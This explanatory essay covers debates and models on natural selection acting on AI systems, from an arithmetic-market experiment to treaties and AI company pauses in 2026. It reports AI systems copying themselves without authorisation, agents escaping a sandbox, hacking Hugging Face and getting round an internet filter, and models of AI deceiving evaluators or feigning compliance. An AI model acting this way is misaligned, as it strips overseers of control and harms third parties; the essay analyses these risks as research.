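Boudry condensed his criticisms into a letter to PNAS in the summer of 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry then responded to them in *What Does AI Want?*

They disagree first about how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario. "Evolvable AI" had said that some current research was approaching it, in particular the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and tests the results. Boudry pointed out that people choose the tests, so this is still breeding. Müller and colleagues replied that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in studies published in 2025 and 2026. They conceded that this ability did not evolve, but said that it opens the way to uncontrolled evolution.

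Escaping human control removes one obstacle to a feral lineage of AI systems, but the lineage would also have to keep finding computers to run on, survive attempts to delete it, and pass on useful changes over many generations. A commenter on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* thought that the boundary between domesticated and feral had already collapsed. According to the commenter, an agent system running on OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated sandbox, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and kept going over a weekend without human intervention. That is a serious loss of control over what the agents were doing, but the commenter did not claim that they influenced which models OpenAI would train next. By Boudry's test, a dog that gets out and bites a neighbour is still domesticated as long as people control its breeding, which affects whether the next generation of dogs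 will bite.

Boudry himself expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He predicts a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. It does sometimes happen, however. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked a fungal disease to the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species. The parasite was new to those animals, as feral AI would be to us.

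### Whether breeding is safe

Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody can predict what a system will do by examining its internal workings. Tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. A system that fails catastrophically in one task out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of completing a test of 1,000 tasks without such a failure. If it then handles a million tasks a day, it will fail catastrophically about 100 times a day.

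Boudry accepts the point about testing but replies that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing the genetics. That is true, but breeders discovered flaws one litter at a time, while a developer can send the same flaw to millions of users in an afternoon.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that it already emerges from training, and that an AI system able to deceive people could use this to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce. Boudry thinks real deception requires something that benefits from it. A moth with false eyes on its wings has more offspring because they fool birds, while nothing about a chatbot's future depends on whether a user believes it. He thinks a model that seems to deceive is continuing the kind of story it learned from human writing.

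This is largely right about a finished model in use, but weaker for training, where answers that fool human raters get reinforced and later versions give more of them. The feedback changes the model's parameters, so this can happen without any creature that has a stake in its own survival. Boudry agrees that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

### What precaution requires

Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues argue that policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

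Boudry objects that the principle counts the risks of acting and ignores the risks of holding back. Fear of nuclear power kept coal plants running, and their smoke killed people. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he allows for special caution where the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

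They agree on the most dangerous case. Their larger disagreement is over the demand, reported by the Hungarian institute, that all reproduction of AI systems remain under complete and centralised human control. Taken literally, that would end the open publication of model weights. Even a small chance of disaster justifies a ban on releasing self-copying agents, because the ban sacrifices little. Central control of all copying would sacrifice a great deal, and pointing to the worst case isn't enough to justify it. The Rio text covers only cost-effective measures.

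They also argued over the question in "Evolvable AI" of whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry replied that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a long history of selection in the wild, which AI lacks. Müller and colleagues said they had meant that the routes by which new diseases reach humans were known beforehand and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, since many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza. If he is right, that is also a reason to doubt that anyone can foresee how AI would go feral.

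### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Szathmáry is known for *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), written with John Maynard Smith, about the few times evolution changed how it works, as when single cells first formed bodies. He warns that evolving AI could bring about another such transition, in which AI replaces or dominates humans. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers a different kind, in which separate things become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole. For example, the ancestors of mitochondria, the structures that power our cells, were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria now reproduce only along with the cell.

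Rainey argues that the partners don't need to start out as a unit, because their surroundings can impose the conditions for selection on them. He calls this scaffolding and illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green, which look yellow when mixed equally. The experimenters grew 60 mixed communities in separate wells. Every two days they picked 30, moved two samples from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. The mixture survived when they picked the yellowest communities instead. Selection among whole communities had overcome selection among the cells inside them, as the norm of repairing channels did for a while in the two villages.

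Natural selection could act on human-AI pairs if society required everyone to carry an AI device and children received copies of the software on their parents' devices. The pairs would then differ, resemble their parents, and have more or fewer children partly because of how well the two partners worked together. Over time each partner would come to depend on the other. Rainey considers such a transition "imminently realizable" and worries that somebody might engineer it with bad intentions. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) likewise argues that growing interdependence could expose humans and AI to selection as a single unit.

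Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three routes for AI systems. They might shape human evolution without reproducing, form lineages of their own that enter into partnership with people, or pass from parents to children as part of growing up. He places today's language models on the first route, because they persist and get updated but leave no offspring. Only the other two could produce a new individual. He also notes that something that arose inside a lineage can break away and become a parasite. A contagious cancer of dogs, for example, began as one dog's own cells and has spread from dog to dog ever since.

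The conditions Rainey describes would be easy to set up, but selection would work at the pace of human generations. If people paired with a certain kind of AI had 10% more children than everyone else, and always passed the pairing on to them, they would need about 96 generations, or some 2,700 years, to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. Developers replace their models every few months, so an assistant inherited from a parent would be decades out of date. Giving every child the latest version instead would remove the variation between families. A family might still hand down the assistant's memories and settings.

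## What models and experiments show about selection on AI

In 2023 *Marginal Revolution* criticized Hendrycks for forecasting doom without a formal model. By late 2026 researchers had built several models of selection on AI, and one team had put AI agents in a market and watched which ones survived. This work can show what selection would do to AI systems under stated conditions, but it doesn't settle whether they are under natural selection today.

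### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI agents answer arithmetic questions for pay. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the only tool they had was for submitting an answer.

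Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. A new agent replaced each of them, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five agents earning the most per round. Sonnet 4.6 also did the rewriting, with instructions to vary the prompt but no hint of what would earn money.

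The agents could not scheme, because they had no information about the payment rules or their own results and no memory of earlier rounds. The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 rounds for each version, including a third version without payments.

| Version | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
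| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Late prompts from the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations". Those from the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

This happened quickly because, under the payment rules, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. At the end, the average agent in that market was still losing 60 units a round, so selection for silence was incomplete. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from one of the original 20.

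### Why accuracy collapsed

The market that charged for tokens had no rule about accuracy, but less accurate agents tended to have higher fitness. In the Price equation, this is a negative covariance between accuracy and fitness. Language models do long calculations better when they write out the steps, so agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Biologists call characteristics that change together in this way correlated traits. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. It was about as strong without selection as with it, so it came from the underlying model.

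The version without selection tested whether rewriting alone could improve the agents. If Sonnet 4.6 tends to add phrases like "work step by step" whenever it varies a prompt, agents will improve even if success has no effect on which prompts get copied. In this version, two agents left at random each round, and copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them, much as in the neutral model of baby names. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that could be chance (p = 0.12), but the rise is large enough to suspect that the rewriting tended to produce longer and better answers.

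The collapse to 10% is therefore the more convincing result, because selection had to work against any such tendency. Both selection and the tendency probably contributed to the rise to 94%. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than without selection (p = 0.04), but the difference in tokens was not significant.

Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and their agents never traded or communicated. More importantly, the experimenters decided that copies of profitable agents would replace bankrupt ones. The experiment shows what follows from that rule, but not how closely real companies follow it. It also requires customers who pay as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. Such customers are rare in accounting but plausible wherever checking an answer costs more than buying it. A market with both fines and token charges would be a fairer test of ordinary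 business, but nobody has yet reported such a test with these agents.

Boudry would call this breeding, since people wrote every rule of the market, yet none of those rules asked for bad arithmetic.

### Approval and cooperation

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou studied competition for an audience by fine-tuning language models on the messages that simulated audiences preferred in sales, elections and social media. In one sales test, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, though such a large percentage increase may reflect a low starting rate.

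This is closer to Van Parijs's reinforcement than to the removal of bankrupt agents, but it suggests the same danger, that reinforcing what an audience rewards can also produce other traits. Because the audiences were themselves language models, the figures are weak evidence of how people would respond.

Competition does not always favour bad behaviour. In an early study, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had agents play a donor game, in which one player gives up some resources to help another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and gave advice to the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. These models are long out of date, so their ranking hardly matters, but the same selection rule produced opposite results in different models, which is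 a good reason to repeat the arithmetic market with other models. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a version without selection, so they could not rule out that the way agents wrote new strategies had caused the changes.

### Systems that design their successors

Randomly rewriting a prompt is a modest change, but an AI system that designed its own successor could deliberately change almost everything in one step. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, asked how much of Fisher's theorem that selection raises average fitness would still hold in that case.

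Harris models the evolution of AI programs as a branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with a fixed probability. No line ever returns to an earlier point, whereas in standard biological models mutations move back and forth among a fixed set of types. People control fitness, which here means the computing power they give to a program's successors, but not which successors a program proposes.

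Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, there are no better programs to select, and fitness falls indefinitely. This can happen because a program that is excellent at its job can still be poor at designing other programs.

What decides the long run is a quantity Harris calls the lineage exponent. If one unit of a program has $Z(t)$ units of descendants after $t$ generations, its lineage exponent is

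$$g=\lim_{t\to\infty} Z(t)^{1/t},$$

or the average growth factor per generation over the whole future of the line. (Some lines fluctuate so wildly that this average never settles, and Harris then works with upper and lower bounds.) A line whose exponent is below that of a rival eventually shrinks to a negligible share. A descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's successes also count as the ancestor's.

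In a hypothetical example, two lines start with equal shares. The brilliant line begins with a fitness of 2, but each of its designs is 10% less fit than the one before. The steady line always has a fitness of 1.2.

| Generation | Fitness of newest brilliant design | Brilliant line's share | Average fitness | Average fitness with locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 82% | 1.18 | 1.46 |
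| 10 | 0.70 | 59% | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 3% | 1.17 | 1.94 |

After five generations the brilliant line makes up 82% of the population, but its newest design is already slightly worse than its rival's. Ten generations later the line has almost disappeared, so its early market share was a misleading guide to which line would win. Without locking, average fitness drops from 1.6 to 0.9 and recovers only to 1.2.

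Under locking, at least a fixed fraction of every program's offspring are exact copies that will only ever copy themselves. The last column assumes 10%. Copies of the first brilliant design then double every generation, whatever happens to its successors, and average fitness approaches 2. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, locking makes average fitness converge on the highest level that any reachable design attains or approaches. Convergence isn't guaranteed if some offspring are merely as fit as their parent, because those offspring may have worse descendants, and average fitness can then keep fluctuating.

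Developers could easily provide something like locking by storing old weights and running them again. But in Harris's model, each program's fitness never changes. An assistant stored five years ago would work as well as it did then, but its users may now expect much more, so its real fitness would probably have fallen.

### When evaluators reward deception

High fitness in AI systems is good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris considers human evaluators whose scores equal the sum of a system's real capability and its skill at deceiving them. If successors inherit the two traits independently, and locking and an upper limit apply, selection drives both to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 points and deception up to 3, the population ends up scoring near 13, with as much deception as the designs allow, even though no evaluator wanted to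 be deceived.

The result depends on the assumption that the two skills are independent. If deceiving evaluators used up effort that a system needed for its work, or if systems caught deceiving lost all their computing power, selection might lead to less deception or none. Harris's proof also concerns averages. Rare failures can continue while almost every program is close to the best, so the proof provides little reassurance if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

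Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests, which would remove the reward for fooling human judges, though systems could still exploit flaws in the tests. In the arithmetic market, selecting on token count ruined the agents' accuracy even though the measure was fully objective.

### Helping people as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models human and AI populations that affect each other's growth, whereas Harris's evaluators stay the same whatever the AI systems do. Each AI line consists of many copies that share weights and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either uses a fraction $c$ of its resources to do something useful for people or puts everything into making more copies. Lo and Zhao call the useful behaviour aligned, whatever the copy's motives.

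If helpful AI systems make society richer and every AI line benefits, the helpful lines bear the burden of helping while their rivals share the gain. Helpfulness can spread only if people give the helpful lines something in return that their rivals don't get.

In the model, that return comes after disasters. With probability $p$ in each cycle, a failure strikes a whole line at once, perhaps through a flaw in its shared weights or a loss of power. People restore helpful copies with probability $s$ and selfish ones with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately they target their help. Let $h$ be the line's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. If restoration is all that people offer, and $s$ is above one half, selection favours a line in which the share of helpful actions is

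$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1}-(1-p)\,\frac{h}{2s-1},$$

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any above 1 as 1.

The first term is the value of insurance. Growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, so one near-total loss can undo many good cycles. A line therefore does better if it keeps some copies that people will want to rescue. The second term reflects selfish copies that people rescue by mistake, and the third reflects copies that the line can rescue without people's help.

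If failures occur in 2% of cycles and the cost is 10%, the helpful share is 20% when people target perfectly and the line cannot restore itself. The share falls to about 15% when people target with 95% accuracy, and to about 4% when the line can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can.

Helpfulness disappears altogether unless targeting accuracy is above $s_{\min}$ or, equivalently, self-rescue is below $h_{\max}$:

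$$s_{\min}=\frac{(1-p)c(1+h)+p}{(1-p)c+2p},\qquad h_{\max}=\frac{(2s-1)p}{(1-p)c}-(1-s).$$

In the same example, selection favours help only if people target with more than 85.5% accuracy, even if the line can't restore itself at all. With perfect targeting, selection stops favouring help once the line can restore itself about 20% as well as people can.

Several things could push a population past these thresholds. Repairing itself might take a line of systems fewer resources than earning rescue from people, in which case selection would switch abruptly from favoring helping people to favoring self-reliance. A growing number of AI systems might have to share a fixed amount of human help. People might also stop distinguishing helpful systems from selfish ones, because checking takes effort and people who don't check still get much of the benefit of others' checking.

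Ordinary rewards affect the result more than anything else in the model. If people also give helpful systems resources between disasters, worth a fraction $B$ of a copy's normal output, selection favours full helpfulness whenever $(2s-1)B\ge c$. With 95% accuracy ($s=0.95$) and helpfulness that uses up 10% of normal output ($c=0.1$), a reward of about 11% is enough. This case seems closer to the present, when companies and customers regularly pay for useful systems. The argument from insurance matters more for systems that can support themselves and need people only in emergencies.

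Punishment is less reliable. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, people cut the growth of systems they judge selfish, but 10% of their judgments are wrong. Systems that really comply do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Below that range, selfish systems do better despite the penalty. Above it, systems that spend resources on looking compliant do best, because people sometimes punish honest ones by mistake.

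### Why some alignment may be too little

Selection sets the amount of help at the level that is best for the AI line, which may be less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful actions increase human population growth, that selfish ones reduce it, and that both effects strengthen as AI systems become more numerous. If $\beta_+$ is the benefit of a helpful action and $\beta_-$ the harm of a selfish one, and AI's influence can grow without limit, the helpful share must exceed

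$$f_{\text{req}}=\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_++\beta_-}.$$

If a selfish action does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, people need more than a third of AI activity to be helpful. A line that helps 15% of the time meets the earlier thresholds but not this one. If AI systems could also outgrow the human population without human assistance, the number of people would fall towards zero even though selection still favoured some help.

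AI lines that can't recover without people, by contrast, collapse before they can eliminate people, because a shrinking human population is less able to restore them. In intermediate cases, the outcome can depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, the helpful share rose high enough to secure human growth within ten human generations in 52% of runs. Early failures helped people by holding back the AI population while the human one grew.

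Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values for a version of the model with no self-rescue and no ordinary rewards. Only 2.4% of the combinations produced enough helpfulness. Adding a reward of 20% raised the share to 36.4%. They caution that these percentages are not probabilities of survival, since nobody knows how likely each combination is.

The link to population growth is the model's weakest part. People in rich countries have fewer children than people in poor ones, so AI could make life much better without increasing the number of humans, or make life worse without reducing that number. The main results also assume that AI lines reach the favoured level of help immediately. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after human control ends, getting close to that level typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, and conditions are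 unlikely to stay the same for that long.

### Three speeds of adaptation

AI systems that learn or search for improvements could adapt much faster than they would through selection alone. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three processes. In Darwinian adaptation, each line's behaviour is fixed and only its share changes. In Lamarckian adaptation, systems also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed adaptation, systems try several variants of themselves each generation and keep the best before learning further.

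Suppose one of two ways of working used to succeed in half of all periods and now succeeds in 80% of them, while the other succeeds in the rest. A line now grows fastest if 80% of its copies work the first way and 20% the second, because some of its copies then succeed in every period. At the start, 1% of systems follow this 80/20 split and the rest still split evenly. Each generation, learning closes 30% of the remaining gap between a system's split and 80/20. In the third process, each system also tries four variants, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half.

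Recovering 99% of the lost growth then takes about 36 generations by selection alone, 7 with inherited learning and 3 or 4 with search. Selection is slow mainly because the well-adapted line starts out rare, whereas learning works even if nobody has the new policy at first.

Learning also weakens selection by making the lines more alike. In this example, if learning closed less than about 18% of the gap each generation, long-run improvement would be slower than with selection alone, so the ranking holds only when learning is effective enough. The example also supports Boudry and Friederich's view that deliberate design makes AI development less Darwinian, since most of the improvement in the faster processes comes from changes within lines.

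Faster adaptation is useful only if the systems are learning the right thing. Lo and Zhao find that when the evaluator has the wrong target, more search brings systems to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real results can correct the error, but it may take a long time.

### What researchers could measure now

Each result depends on quantities that the modellers or experimenters chose. Researchers could already measure some of them.

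| Quantity | Where it matters | Can researchers measure it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a rewarded trait and an unrewarded one | Arithmetic market | Yes, by testing many versions of a system on both |
| Changes that copying makes without selection | Arithmetic market | Yes, by copying at random and watching for drift |
| Extra score a system gains by deceiving people | Harris | Partly, by comparing ratings with later checks |
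| How often people renew or fund the more helpful system | Lo and Zhao on coexistence | Partly, if researchers can agree on which system is more helpful |
| Chance of a failure that wipes out a whole line | Lo and Zhao on coexistence | No, for lack of a record of such failures |
| Effect of AI on human population growth | Lo and Zhao on coexistence | No, because too many other things affect it |
| Fraction of a gap that learning closes each generation | Lo and Zhao on speed | Yes, on tasks with a known best answer |

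The finding about correlated traits would be the easiest to test outside a simulation. Many companies try several prompts for the same job and record cost and customer ratings. An auditor could sample old answers to check whether the cheaper prompts that companies kept were less accurate, and whether the loss of accuracy was greater in jobs where nobody had been checking the answers. If accuracy had not fallen even in those jobs, the collapse in the arithmetic market would look like a result of its unusually simple rules.

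## Whether the process can be directed or stopped

People who dislike the results of competition can change what it rewards, control what anyone may copy, or end the competition. A town that wanted fewer night bakeries could tax them until they grew no faster than day bakeries, stop licensing new ones, or put every bakery under one owner, who would set the hours.

A tax or a licence works only where the town has authority. If the next town has neither, its night bakeries can keep growing and sell their bread across the boundary. Some writers on the long-term future think this problem recurs at every level of government, so that only an authority over the whole world could solve it.

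### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how competition could keep producing complex, intelligent life while removing everything that makes such life worth having. He imagined a future in which minds run as software that can copy itself in moments.

In one of his scenarios, an uploaded mind (a software copy of somebody's brain) outsources its mental work, much as a firm hires an accountant. It might replace its own arithmetic with a better standard module, and later its language and planning too. The economy could end up as a network of specialised modules, with no whole mind left and perhaps nobody conscious. In another scenario, minds stay conscious but give up music, jokes and games. People may have evolved a taste for these partly because they display intelligence and health. If an auditor can certify an agent's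 abilities more efficiently, an agent that spends time on such activities falls behind one that spends it working.

Bostrom offered these as possibilities. The one about consciousness is especially uncertain, because nobody knows whether a system could do all that work without being conscious.

How quickly this could happen depends on how fast the population grows. Suppose eudaemonic agents, Bostrom's term for agents whose lives we would value, spend a tenth of their income on pleasures, while the others reinvest everything and grow by 5% a year. Eudaemonic agents would then grow half a percentage point more slowly each year, the same gap as in the example of farmers and foragers, so replacement would again take more than 1,800 years. If the others are software and double in number every month, spending the same tenth on pleasures would create a much larger gap in growth rates, and replacement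 would take 11 years.

Bostrom proposed changing which agents multiply, for instance by taxing those that care only about growth and subsidising eudaemonic ones. But any group that escaped the tax would outgrow the rest. So if humane pursuits put agents at a lasting competitive disadvantage, he argued, only a singleton can protect those pursuits, meaning a world order with a single highest-level decision maker able to prevent competition from deciding outcomes. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a set of global norms that everyone effectively enforced.

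### The risks of a singleton

A singleton that made a mistake would make it everywhere. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that the example of freer and richer neighbours has helped to undermine totalitarian governments, and that a totalitarian world government would have no neighbours. If Hanson is right that norms drift once cultures stop competing, a singleton's norms could drift too. Competition would also continue inside it, where officials would still rise partly through skill at winning promotion and departments would still grow through skill at winning budgets.

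In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers how a world government might form. States might gradually hand over power, or one state might conquer the others after its economy or weapons pulled far ahead. An attempt at conquest could easily cause a catastrophe. The government would then have to last, and even a million years is only a small part of the time left before the Earth stops supporting life.

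Assadi thinks two other conditions could also stop competition from deciding the future. One is strong coordination among many independent parties. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along by one spot each day. They policed the system themselves, which was practical because a fisher who found somebody in his spot knew at once who had cheated. The other is a defensive advantage so large that a society can ignore its rivals, as Japan once could because of the sea.

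If only these three conditions could stop competition, the chance that competition decides the outcome is at least the chance that none of them holds. Giving each condition a 30% chance of holding if the others fail implies a 34% chance that none holds. To get that below 5%, someone would have to give each condition about a 63% chance. This calculation is a useful check on overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be bad. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one that almost nobody would have chosen, and leaves open how good or bad it would be.

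The dangers of a singleton are serious enough that the case for one depends on how much humane values handicap those who hold them in competition. Bostrom assumed that there is some handicap. Two writers have tried to estimate how large it would be in an extreme hypothetical race.

### Hanson's race between the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists spreading through space. They land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars, where the first to arrive takes everything. Let $N$ be the number of seeds a colony launches and $A$ the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. Each colony then founds, on average,

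$$G = \frac{N}{A}$$

new ones, as long as the stars ahead are still free.

If $N$ is 1,000 and $A$ is 500, then $G$ is 2. Colonists at the front could launch sooner or fly farther, lose more seeds, and still replace themselves while pulling ahead of everyone else. Some eventually would, and those who didn't would no longer be at the front. The front therefore ends up moving at the fastest speed that keeps $G$ at 1. At that speed, each colony only just replaces itself and has nothing left for other purposes.

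Colonists in this position would give up almost anything for tougher seeds. Doubling the distance a seed can penetrate replaces $A$ with its square root. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, then one in a million survives if the seeds can penetrate twice as far, and one in a thousand if they can penetrate four times as far.

Colonists who fell behind would abandon their settlements to chase the front. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He was trying to explain why we see no sign of aliens, and his explanation requires colonists with varied aims, no enforceable property rights in unclaimed stars, and a race long enough for selection to take full effect. A later paper, *Space races*, questions whether the race would last that long. Hanson's seeds make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on, but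 colonists who could travel much farther in one journey would need only a few generations.

Coordination could also prevent the race, but only if it came early. Hanson (2008) argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that a rich and fast-growing home system could overtake and punish colonists who broke the rules. Once growth at home slowed and enough colonists with different aims were moving away quickly, the home system could no longer catch them. He gave his whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of describing at least 5% of our descendants.

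### Expanding first and spending later

Carl Shulman answered the argument on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), by imagining two civilisations. The Locusts care only about expanding. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, but they can expand as fast as the Locusts until they reach the last accessible galaxies, and only then use their resources to create those lives.

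The Eudaimonians' values then slow them only because their probes have to carry a reminder. A probe needs enormous files on navigation and engineering anyway, so instructions about what to do afterwards might take up a billionth more storage. Storage is only a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow the probe by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the random differences that meteorites and the spacing of stars would cause.

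Even that handicap would eventually be decisive if the supply of free stars were unlimited. But the race will end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. This limit also gives the Eudaimonians a reason to stop burning resources, because extra speed gains them less and less as the remaining free galaxies run out.

The first comment on the post agreed, provided that the colonists had great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a human who has it. He also expected error-correcting codes to keep a probe's goals intact over billions of years. Such codes would protect against accidental copying errors, but a colony that designed its own successors, as the programs in Harris's model do, could change its goals without one.

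Another commenter doubted that the Eudaimonians could defend what they had won. If they couldn't, they would have to put everything into weapons and the spending would never start. Hanson's 2008 chapter partly supports Shulman on this point. Hanson assumes that a moderately developed colony can defend itself for much less than an invader would have to spend, and concludes that the race selects only weakly against leaving a few settlers behind, who could fill the whole region with life. But he expects the settlers' character to be fairly arbitrary, so his argument shows that there would be room for humane settlers but not that they would be the ones to use it.

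Shulman's reasoning is convincing for his own case but much harder to apply on Earth. A company has no equivalent of a last galaxy to reach, because there is always another market to enter or model to build. A firm that plans to treat people well once it has won may therefore never decide that it has won. By then, its managers will also have spent years being promoted for something other than treating people well. And until the Eudaimonians start spending their resources on well-being, they behave just like the Locusts, so their plans don't help people while the race lasts.

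### Guns in Japan

Rivals have sometimes appeared to give up an advantage altogether. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, told the best-known such story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese made excellent firearms in the sixteenth century but went back to the sword after 1637, for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this the only time in history that anyone had successfully turned back the clock.

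Japanese historians have found that Japan did not give up the gun. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) sets out their evidence, much of it from surveys that local lords made of their own territories. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class owned 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586 by 1836. Villagers used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer off the crops. The famous "sword hunt" of 1588 was mainly about who could carry swords, which marked a person's class.

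Shooting at people did become rare. In 1610 the shogunate, Japan's military government, threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also seem to have had an unwritten understanding. Protesters brought guns to uprisings but fired them only as signals, and lords generally held their fire because they would have lost their legitimacy if they shot villagers.

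Japan achieved restraint only after a century of civil war had ended with one government over all the domains. By then, villagers no longer needed to defend themselves against their neighbours, and no foreign army was near. Because restraint came after the rivalry ended, the case supports Bostrom's view more than Perrin's. The understanding between lords and villagers is more encouraging, since it rested on more than fear of the shogunate.

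### A treaty between real rivals

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a better test because the United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies while they kept it. Each agreed not to build a nationwide defence against the other's nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. The treaty held until the United States withdrew in 2002.

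A nationwide defence needs huge radars that take years to build and that satellites can photograph, so neither side could gain much by cheating before the other found out. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The treaty also required a fairly small sacrifice, since missile defences were expensive and probably wouldn't have worked well. Both countries went on adding nuclear warheads for more than a decade. So the treaty shows that rivals can keep a promise when each can see what the other is doing and would have time to respond, but not that they would give up something they badly wanted. AI companies can see less of what their rivals are doing and have less time to respond. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what is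 running in it, and a company with a better model can start winning customers within weeks.

### The AI companies in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026). This fits the claim that competition puts organizations that show restraint at a disadvantage, though it shows only that Anthropic expected such a disadvantage.

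OpenAI's behaviour that summer fits less well. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) says that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent got round the filter meant to keep it off the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that month that OpenAI would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

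These pauses were a disadvantage because rivals did not pause. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on the 30th. Yet investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Reuters reported on 29 September, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That was an asking price, and it came too soon to reflect any customers lost in the autumn.

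It is also unclear how much of this was restraint. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and official inquiries, and a Senate inquiry into OpenAI had already begun. Stopping may have been the profitable choice rather than an advantage given up on principle. If so, the episode resembles the history of the airlines, which became safer because crashes were public and expensive.

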